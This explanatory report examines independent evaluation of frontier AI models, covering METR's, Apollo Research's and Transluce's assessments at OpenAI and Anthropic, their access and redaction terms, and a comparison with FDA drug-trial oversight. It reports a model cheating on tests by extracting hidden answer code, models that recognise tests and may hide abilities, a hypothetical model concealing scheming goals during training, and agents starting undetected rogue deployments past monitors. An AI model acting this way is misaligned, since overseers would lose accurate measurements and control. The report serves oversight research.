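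Test scores can also be too high, because models cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate of its time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored such runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
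| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

METR considered none of these estimates robust. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. This judgement is reasonable, but it relies more on OpenAI's evidence than on METR's own measurement.

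A company deciding whether a model is safe to release needs an upper bound on its abilities, which these tests cannot provide directly. METR therefore leaves a margin. In November 2025, it made a deliberately pessimistic projection that OpenAI's models could reach a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It allowed for up to 20 hours and argued that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short to pose the dangers it was considering. METR later estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.4, which was in use by that April, at about 6 hours, excluding cheating.

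The margin has since become much smaller. Even when METR counted all of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as failure, the upper end of the model's interval was 40 hours, twice the level METR had allowed for.

### Tests that the model recognises

A short test may also leave too little time to deal with evaluation awareness. Apollo Research reportedly gave no formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for this reason. The explanation is plausible because Anthropic reported in its system card, as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, that the model could often tell tests from real use even when it didn't mention the difference. If Apollo Research did withhold a verdict, that was more useful to readers than a favorable result it did not trust.

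Apollo Research found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend) than earlier models. In 16 per cent of samples, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned that its alignment was being tested, compared with 43 per cent for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. But OpenAI cautions in its summary that the newer model may simply be less open about what it recognises.

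In an earlier test, Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might cause its developers to remove its abilities or block its release. The model still answered the questions correctly, but in 52 per cent of these samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test. None of the comparison samples without the incentive showed signs that strong. The correct answers are therefore only weak evidence that the model would not hide its abilities if it believed the consequences were real.

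### Tests that come after internal use and training

By the time an outside evaluator receives a model, the company's staff may have been using it for months. METR pointed out that if it had found serious dangers in GPT-5, the best time to add safeguards would already have passed. Those dangers could arise when OpenAI used the model internally, or if someone stole the weights. METR wants companies to assess them before or during training, with enough margin to cover later models.

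A model's final checkpoint doesn't show how the model came to behave as it does. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) explains why this could matter for scheming. Suppose that, halfway through training, a model starts to write that it should please its graders in order to protect its own goals. The developer notices and adds training examples with more acceptable reasoning, and the model stops writing this. It may have lost those goals, or it may still have them and no longer write about them. An evaluator who receives only the final checkpoint has no earlier version to compare it with and may not know that the problem ever arose.

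Apollo Research proposes that outsiders test intermediate checkpoints, inspect training data, and review a log of how the developer responded to warning signs, and it hopes to carry out such assessments itself. It thinks scheming would likely be much easier to detect during training, but is very uncertain about this. The log would be useful either way, because evaluators could see from it which problems the developer had tried to train away.

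GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour were fairly obvious, and OpenAI had detected incidents internally and told METR about them. This reassured METR because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse problems. METR might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because it could have learned to avoid detection. METR considers this impossible to check in an ordinary test before release, which is one argument for placing evaluators inside companies.

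### Who controls publication

OpenAI has published extracts from its contracts with outside evaluators. The extracts require evaluators to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing their work, and they treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers to pay all its evaluators, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results.

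OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential information, and it says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of their review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on private information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

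SecureBio's published rules are stricter. They let developers identify business secrets in a report before publication, but not remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio also publishes its own reports so that companies cannot take its findings out of context. These rules are hard to reconcile with the contract terms OpenAI has published, though those terms are only examples and SecureBio's contract may be different.

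Readers can compare what the evaluators of GPT-5.6 Sol wrote with what OpenAI quoted. OpenAI included the unflattering result that the railfree version could get past DNA screening. But its summary of SecureBio's work did not include a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 66 per cent of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90 per cent. This may be because SecureBio ran the test after the model's limited release.

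OpenAI was more selective with METR's findings. It reported the unusually high rate of cheating and METR's view that the time horizon was unreliable, but left out the three estimates and the warning about future models. It also added its own explanation, that the model may cheat because OpenAI trained it to be more persistent. Readers could find these differences because OpenAI linked to METR's full report.

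They also need to check which version an evaluator tested. SecureBio relied on OpenAI's word that one of its checkpoints represented the version planned for release. Since August 2026, OpenAI has had two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol in use under the same name, which it distinguishes by month of release. ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning test and is unrelated to ARC Evals, tested a preview of o3 in December 2024. When OpenAI released o3 the following April, it confirmed to ARC Prize that the public version was a different model.

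### Companies' reasons for limiting these tests

Companies have good security reasons for limiting the access they give evaluators. A model that never refuses could also help criminals, and competitors could use large numbers of raw reasoning transcripts to train their own models. By default, OpenAI gives evaluators versions intended for the public, and it provides deeper access when a test requires it. METR agrees that companies should be able to check reports for secrets. But a contract could let a company remove technical details without letting it block conclusions about safety.

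Longer tests also take up staff time and can delay a release. Apollo Research argues that assessing training while it is under way could avoid the delay. But some experiments are too large for most outside groups. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models, it fine-tuned them to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make them. It asked outsiders to review its methods and results rather than repeat the work, because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the equipment and expertise. OpenAI changed its procedure on the reviewers' advice and published its reasons for rejecting some of their other recommendations. The review was a useful check on the method, but the reviewers had no independent measurement to compare with OpenAI's.

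The methods are also immature. Apollo Research concedes that nobody yet knows the correct way to test for scheming, even with perfect access. Companies are reluctant to share sensitive training data until evaluators have proven methods, but evaluators need such data to develop them. Apollo Research suggests starting with data from older training runs, or with the data used between two checkpoints that behave very differently.

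About a year after it began testing, AISI judged in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that the science was too new for independent tests to certify that a system is safe. It also said it was far from being able to claim that it could elicit abilities close to what a determined user could achieve. AISI starts with automated tests that take a few days and adds expert testing if the results are worrying. Its most thorough assessments can take several weeks, while SecureBio had the GPT-5.5 checkpoints for eight days.

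## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Testing a finished model comes too late to catch some risks. Apollo Research argues that such testing could not have caught the intrusion into Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. To study these risks, evaluators need to know what a company's models do before release and how its staff supervise them.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was the first attempt to do this at several companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. Each company also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the company was progressing.

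METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It looked at what harmful actions the agents could take, whether they might attempt any, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it highly robust against security and monitoring. METR expected the second finding to become substantially less reassuring within months as models improved.

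METR first wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what unpublished information METR could disclose. No company had the right to approve the public report. METR stated at the top of the public report that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR decided what counted as important and admits that this was subjective. The companies also removed some interesting details that supported METR's main claims, without any note to readers.

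A company could also withdraw without public notice at any point before it approved the release of its information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. Companies with the most to hide have the most reason to withdraw, so the four that stayed may look better than the industry as a whole.

METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers can't tell from the report which of the four companies supervises its agents worst.

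### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He supported placing outside evaluators inside the leading companies and named METR as a suitable one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he also supported independent evaluators with employee-like access (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press).

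"Employee-like" access could mean many things. An engineer at an AI company can usually message a colleague or try out a new model without negotiating each request, but may have no access to another team's training data. Employees also don't normally publish reports on their employer. An evaluator with an engineer's access and no right to publish could report its findings only to the company.

The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter therefore focused on the terms of the work, especially openness and pay. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the pledges may have little effect if evaluators have too few resources or companies give their findings little weight.

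Evaluators disagree about how to use this access. Apollo Research wants developers to make specific safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or falsify. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, thinks this is premature because companies' current claims are too vague to verify and leave out important questions. She would rather evaluators investigate open questions as scientists do and publish as much evidence as they can.

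METR's work at Anthropic was an open investigation, while Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI is built around four claims. An evaluator who checks only a company's claims may miss a danger that the company never mentioned. An open investigation can find such dangers, but it may end in a judgement that is hard for others to check.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had already started work at Anthropic when Amodei published his essay. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it studied whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from using AI in the research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the staffing at about two and a half full-time people, which over eleven weeks is roughly half a year of one person's work. The team held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff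 and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, an article by a consultant (Brinsa, 2026), reports that METR also saw internal training metrics and scores for unreleased models. One useful detail was the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees, because a model can speed up research inside the company long before its release, or without ever being released. An outsider who relies on release dates will notice the progress late and miss the unreleased models.

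The access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not request or receive use of the unreleased models, so it relied on scores that Anthropic supplied for them. It could compare those scores with other records and question researchers about them, but it could not rerun a benchmark to check the result.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. At least in this assessment, METR did not have access to the company's newest models, which most employees could use.

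In a separate, shorter evaluation before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of API access to the model, could see its reasoning, and could run its own tasks. But Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary for the system card. In the embedded assessment, by contrast, METR could not try the newest models, but it had sole control of its methods and conclusions, and Anthropic could only remove non-public information.

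### The estimate that progress had doubled

METR published its findings on 5 November. Most of the team judged that Anthropic's models were probably improving at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025 on well-specified tasks, meaning those that a program or a language model can grade. The estimate may not apply to open-ended work, such as deciding which experiment is worth running.

The benchmark evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how steeply the score rose in the two periods:

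acceleration = (points gained per year since October 2025) ÷ (points gained per year from March 2024 to October 2025)

The result was 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, one recent year produced nearly as much measured progress as two earlier years.

This interval understates the true uncertainty because it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. When METR varied its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean Anthropic had hardly sped up, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

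Including models from all developers gave a figure of 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations for the lower number: the data may understate Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The first would matter a great deal because the estimate is a ratio of recent to earlier progress. If the index had risen by 10 points a year in the earlier period and 19 points a year since, for example, the ratio would be 1.9. If the measurements had missed some early progress and the true earlier rate was 13.5 points a year, the ratio would fall to 1.4 with no change in recent progress.

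METR also used interviews and other internal evidence to reach its overall judgement. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

METR's estimate of AI's contribution is even less certain. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. On the simplest reading, if progress had doubled, Anthropic would have been improving its models at 1.2 times the old rate without that contribution. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more.

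Anthropic employees also answered informal polls on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Their average answer was that Anthropic's best internal model had sped up their own work about 12-fold. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but it is compatible with a doubling for the company. Suppose that 55 per cent of the time on a project goes on work that AI makes 12 times faster, while the rest goes on waiting for training runs that take as long as before. The project would then finish

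1 ÷ (0.45 + 0.55/12) ≈ 2.0

times as fast. An evaluator who had only the polls could therefore overestimate the acceleration sixfold.

### Two versions of Anthropic's August risk report

An evaluator inside a company can compare the company's public statements with its private documents. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report and gave METR a fuller private version. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

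Anthropic was less definite in the private version, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

The public statement that the figure was "less than two" was literally true, since the figure was 1.97. But readers could not have known how close to 2 it was, or that Anthropic thought the figure might already have passed 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, and judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

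The difference matters because Anthropic has an early warning threshold for the risks of automated AI research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). A reader with only the public version would have had much less reason to suspect this.

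METR had criticised Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, for different reasons. In that report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) objected to the small sample and the coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

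METR said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the February report. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. It then published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make, so readers could follow the criticisms and see what had changed.

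### What readers can check after the redactions

Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) can see much less of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The assessment includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

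Outsiders can still check part of the argument by rerunning public benchmarks on Anthropic's released models, reading the public risk report, and looking for errors in METR's description of its analysis. They can't check the scores of unreleased models, and they lack some of the evidence METR used to weigh AI against hiring and other explanations. Someone who thinks the true acceleration is nearer 1.1 than 2 can't tell whether the redacted evidence would change their mind.

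METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on a difficult question, on which its own team was not unanimous, as well as its honesty. Cotra had argued in September that outsiders generally have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but should be able to see enough evidence to form their own opinions. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that the redactions left readers more dependent on its judgement than they should ideally be.

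Anthropic said it redacted "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a good reason to withhold some of the material. A detailed account of how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its research could help competitors do the same, and anyone worried about the pace of AI development should want to avoid that. Cotra points out that AI companies learn about each other's work mainly from what they publish. Publication can therefore spread both good safety practices and ways to develop AI faster.

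The same reason is less convincing when the reader is a parliamentary committee, which does not build AI models, although a leak could reach companies that do. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. She did not offer a compromise, such as letting a few members read the report under supervision.

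Another compromise would be to delay publication, since research methods that are valuable secrets in 2026 may be common knowledge two years later. Anthropic could publish a hash of the full report now and the report itself once the secrets had lost their value. Readers could then confirm that the text had not changed and judge how well METR had interpreted the evidence.

White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. This is weak confirmation, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published its conclusions, and investors might welcome faster progress even if it alarmed regulators.

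### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI divided its first embedded assessments among Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They will evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026. Transluce is a non-profit research laboratory, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability. The table draws on the two organisations' plans and on OpenAI's descriptions, which the newsletter writer Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

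| Organisation | What it will examine | Main access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour in training and tests, and monitoring records |
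| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents |
| Goodfire | Training runs, to monitor them and find faults | Models' internal activity |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results on tasks. OpenAI chose its largest reinforcement learning run for METR to examine, which makes it harder to suspect the company of picking an easy case. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. But its findings will not necessarily apply to smaller or later runs.

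The arrangement with METR follows earlier work on monitoring. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring system during a three-week test. OpenAI and METR have agreed in principle to another such assessment.

Goodfire's role is closer to consulting, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. OpenAI's own researchers will be the main readers of Goodfire's findings and will use them to improve safety, although Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns. Its work could make the models safer without giving the public much independent evidence that they are safe. Mowshowitz also relays a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

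### The access behind Apollo Research's four claims

Apollo Research is sending six people to work within OpenAI for four months. If all six work full time, that is about four times the staff time METR spent at Anthropic. They will assess the four claims about models' attempts to subvert their developers' control. Apollo Research plans one public report on the first claim, about training, and another on the remaining three.

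OpenAI has described the access for the first of the assessment's two stages in a single list, without saying which items relate to which claims. The table matches items to claims by subject.

| Claim | Access that bears on it | What could still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Training data, checkpoints, and records of OpenAI's interventions in training | Data and checkpoints outside the selection |
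| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | Released and unreleased models, OpenAI's test results, and computing power for new tests | Subversion that a model hides because it recognises the tests |
| No model attempted subversion during internal use | Monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged | Attempts that no monitor flagged |
| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Monitoring systems, and models for new tests | Reasoning that a model does not put into words |

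The access seems most useful for checking the first claim. If OpenAI saw a warning sign and trained it away, the intervention records should show this, and the evaluators could compare checkpoints from before and after that training.

The third claim is harder to verify because OpenAI's list includes flagged behaviour but does not mention records of ordinary use that raised no alarm. If the monitors caught 80 per cent of attempts at subversion, a single attempt would have a 20 per cent chance of escaping notice, but the chance that ten independent attempts all escaped would be about 1 in 10 million. An empty list of flags would therefore be strong evidence against frequent attempts, but not against a single one. If the monitors caught only 30 per cent, three independent attempts would all escape about a third of the time. The chance that they all escaped would be higher still if the attempts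 shared a trick that the monitors could not recognise.

The evaluators therefore can't interpret a lack of flags until they know how well the monitors work, which is the subject of the fourth claim. Reading a random sample of unflagged records would also help, although it could easily miss one rare attempt.

### Rules about what the evaluators can publish

Apollo Research can talk to OpenAI researchers for context on the records. But it cannot publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest to something, Apollo Research can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

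Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a weekend in July. If the monitoring records show a gap, Apollo Research can report it without an attestation from OpenAI, subject to redaction. Otherwise, Apollo needs OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, readers will learn that it refused an attestation, but not that the attestation was about a monitor being off.

This rule is defensible, since an employee may misremember or not know the whole story. But it gives OpenAI the most control over facts that exist only in its employees' memories, which outsiders are least able to check in any other way.

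Interviews are also less useful if employees are afraid to speak openly. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust" over sensitive information, according to the Associated Press article "OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks". OpenAI said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute that account, and one of them, Tomek Korbak, said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job.

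OpenAI can also ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. The ban on redacting findings simply for being unfavourable is valuable, but OpenAI can still remove the confidential evidence that would make such a finding convincing.

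Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in more detail. Transluce staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December. OpenAI must approve each of them and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

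This is more informative than a general statement that access was limited. If OpenAI refuses to provide the transcripts for one test, for example, readers can give less weight to Transluce's conclusions about that test. Transluce will also document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If other evaluators do the same, readers can compare conditions at different companies.

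Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can see it in advance and request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though Transluce will have access to at least one.

This second restriction removes much of what makes an embedded assessment useful to the public. Outsiders can already test released models through the API, without the raw chain of thought, but they cannot test internal models. If Transluce found serious deception in an internal model, it could not publish the result, so a public report with no such finding will not be evidence that OpenAI's internal models are honest.

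Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee can act on evidence that the public never sees. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee. Transluce says the committee is independent of OpenAI's management, but the public will have no direct way to tell whether the committee acted on a finding about an internal model.

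### Pay and dependence on the company

METR takes no payment for its evaluations and relies on donations. Anthropic gave it free tokens for its work there, and METR used them mostly to analyse data. Transluce and its staff are taking no payment from OpenAI, which will cover the computing costs and provide devices and temporary workspace.

Refusing payment removes the most obvious reason to please a company, but evaluators still depend on companies for access. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. An embedded evaluator can meet the financial part of this standard, but the operational part is much harder because the evaluator cannot work inside a company that does not invite it back. METR takes no fee but has acknowledged that its working relationships influenced the Frontier Risk Report, which shows that this problem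 arises in practice.

Cotra suggests that publishing the evidence would help here too. If evaluators have to explain what evidence they used and how they analysed it, other scientists can judge which of them are competent, and companies will find it harder to get away with hiring friendly evaluators. Redactions weaken this check, because when a company removes most of the important evidence, a careful evaluator and a compliant one can produce similar-looking reports.

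### Whether the pilots keep OpenAI's promise

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that the pilots do not fulfil Altman's pledge of employee-level access. He reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. OpenAI says the pilots meet its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but objects that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier and much stronger pledge, and he suspects that the company is retreating from it.

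OpenAI says each assessor receives the access that its evaluation needs, including some of the internal resources OpenAI's own researchers use. This is a sensible way to plan a narrow test, since someone checking the quality of alignment tests may not need the whole code base. But it requires the evaluator and the company to know in advance what will be relevant, whereas an employee who notices something odd in one set of records can often look for an explanation in another.

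Transluce, one of the participants, agrees with the critics on the narrower question of what to call the access. It says its own arrangement is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details.

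## Drug trials and who sees the patient records

OpenAI decides which outside evaluators to admit and what to show them. A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States has much less choice, because it needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which expects data on every patient in the main trials. The company, called the sponsor, still designs the trial, pays for it and recruits the doctors who carry it out. In most such trials, patients randomly receive either the drug or a placebo, a dummy treatment that looks the same. Ideally, neither the patients nor their doctors know which treatment it is until the trial is over.

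A drug trial usually produces a claim about rates, for example that 60 per cent of patients recover on the drug and 45 per cent on the placebo. How well an outsider can check this claim depends on which record of the trial they can get.

### Three records of one trial

| Record | What it contains | Who normally receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Journal article | A summary of about ten pages, with averages and selected side effects | Readers of the journal |
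| Clinical study report | The sponsor's full account of the plan, conduct and results, often thousands of pages long | Regulators, and sometimes the public |
| Patient-level data | Datasets with a separate record of each participant, and the case report forms that doctors filled in at each visit | The sponsor holds everything; the FDA receives the datasets and some of the forms; other researchers need the sponsor's agreement |

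The patient forms that go to the FDA include those of people who died or left the trial because of a side effect. European regulators have generally worked from study reports without asking for the datasets.

Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar (2012), in *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*, describe clinical study reports as the most complete record of a trial, and complain that companies and regulators have historically kept them confidential. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* shows how much information journal readers miss. Researchers at IQWiG, the German institute that assesses medicines, looked for 12 items of information about each trial, such as how it randomised patients and what side effects occurred. Study reports gave complete information on 90 per cent of the items, and journal articles on 46 per cent. IQWiG had study reports for 101 of its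 268 trials, and those trials may have been better documented than the rest, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### How the FDA checks a sponsor's claim

The FDA's checks begin before the trial does. The sponsor files a protocol, a plan that states which patients can take part, how many the trial needs, which outcome matters most and how statisticians will analyse it. Without a fixed plan, a sponsor could measure many outcomes and report the ones that turned out well. Suppose a useless drug is compared with a placebo on 20 unrelated outcomes, and each has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to show an effect. The chance of at least one false success is

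1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

Sponsors can amend the plan, but changes made after they know which patients received the drug are much less trustworthy.

After the trial, the sponsor submits its datasets, and the FDA's statisticians repeat the main analysis and try other reasonable methods to see whether the result holds. For example, suppose 30 of 100 patients on a drug drop out because of nausea and 40 of the other 70 improve, while 5 of 100 patients on the placebo drop out and 45 of the other 95 improve. Among patients who finished, 57 per cent improved on the drug and 47 per cent on the placebo. Counting the dropouts as failures reverses the result, to 40 per cent against 45 per cent. The FDA can do this calculation from the datasets, but a reader of the published article can do it only if the article reports the dropouts.

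Because a dishonest doctor could invent data, FDA inspectors visit some of the clinics and compare what was submitted with the patients' medical notes. In 2002 they visited the doctor who had enrolled the most patients, more than 400, in a safety trial of the antibiotic Ketek, and uncovered fraud. She later went to prison. The FDA can also bar doctors from future trials and refuse to approve a drug. But if one clinic in 100 had invented its data and inspectors chose five at random, they would have only a 5 per cent chance of visiting it, so they favour clinics with unusually many patients or unusual results.

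The FDA can object to a trial's design but does not normally run its own trials. The sponsor therefore decides, within limits, which patients to study, for how long, and what to measure, and re-analyzing the data cannot recover outcomes that nobody recorded.

The FDA's conclusions also may not reach doctors. *The FDA considered the key Auvelity trial negative* (Kennedy, November 2026) describes an antidepressant trial that a leading psychiatry journal published as clearly positive, although the FDA had judged it negative. Kennedy, a psychiatrist who made the same case in a letter to the journal, spent more than 200 hours reading FDA documents, trial documents and legal filings. Anyone could have found the discrepancy, but few doctors have that much time to study one drug.

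### Rejection letters and press releases

When the FDA declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a letter explaining why. For many years these letters were confidential, and most people learned about them only from the company. In a 2015 BMJ paper, Peter Lurie and colleagues, who worked at the FDA and could read the letters, compared 61 of them with the companies' press releases.

The companies issued no press release for 11 of the letters, and another 13 press releases included none of the statements in the letter. Overall, the press releases included only 93 of the FDA's 687 statements about its reasons, or 14 per cent. A short announcement can't cover every technical objection, but the serious omissions are harder to excuse. The FDA asked for a new trial of safety or effectiveness in 32 letters, but only 19 of the press releases mentioned this. In seven letters, it reported a higher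 death rate among patients who took the drug, and only one company told the public.

In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 past rejection letters, mostly about drugs it had since approved. It released another 89 that September, including letters about drugs it had not approved, and promised to publish future letters promptly. It blacks out trade secrets and personal information. Investors and patients can now compare a company's announcement with the FDA's reasons, but they can't repeat the FDA's analysis because the datasets remain confidential.

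### Tamiflu

Governments stockpiled the influenza drug oseltamivir, which the Swiss company Roche sells as Tamiflu, in case of a pandemic. Researchers from Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, wanted to check whether the drug prevented complications such as pneumonia, but much of the evidence was in trials that Roche had not published in full.

In December 2009 Roche promised in the BMJ to make full study reports available to researchers. When asked later why it had not given them to the Cochrane group, Roche told The BMJ that it had supplied 3,200 pages of "very detailed information" and that results of all its completed trials were available as articles or summaries. Doshi and colleagues in the Cochrane group still lacked the complete reports in 2012. The reports arrived in late 2013, after a four-year campaign by Cochrane researchers and BMJ editors, according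 to MDedge's *New data question oseltamivir's influenza efficacy, safety*.

The group eventually obtained 107 study reports on Tamiflu and a similar drug, zanamivir, from the two manufacturers and the European Medicines Agency (EMA). *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) based its main analysis of Tamiflu on 20 trials with 9,623 participants. The table shows the results for adults who took Tamiflu as a treatment.

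| Outcome | Effect of Tamiflu compared with placebo |
|---|---|
| Time until symptoms first eased | 16.8 hours shorter (6.3 days instead of 7) |
| Admission to hospital | No significant difference |
| Serious complications | No significant difference |
| Pneumonia, as reported by patients without confirmation | One fewer case for every 100 people treated |
| Nausea | One extra case for every 28 people treated |
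| Vomiting | One extra case for every 22 people treated |

Tamiflu also reduced the chance of developing influenza symptoms when taken preventively. But in those trials it caused about one extra psychiatric problem for every 94 people who took it.

Tamiflu's benefit against pneumonia was no longer significant in the five trials that used a more detailed form to record the illness. None of the trials defined pneumonia, and none of the treatment trials reported cases confirmed by X-ray. The reviewers could tell from the study reports that the evidence was weak, but they could not replace the missing X-rays. They concluded that the trials did not settle whether Tamiflu prevents complications.

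The trials were also too small to rule out a valuable reduction in hospital admissions. The 95 per cent confidence interval allowed for a difference of nearly one admission per 100 patients in either direction, and a drug that kept one patient in 100 out of hospital would be very valuable in a pandemic.

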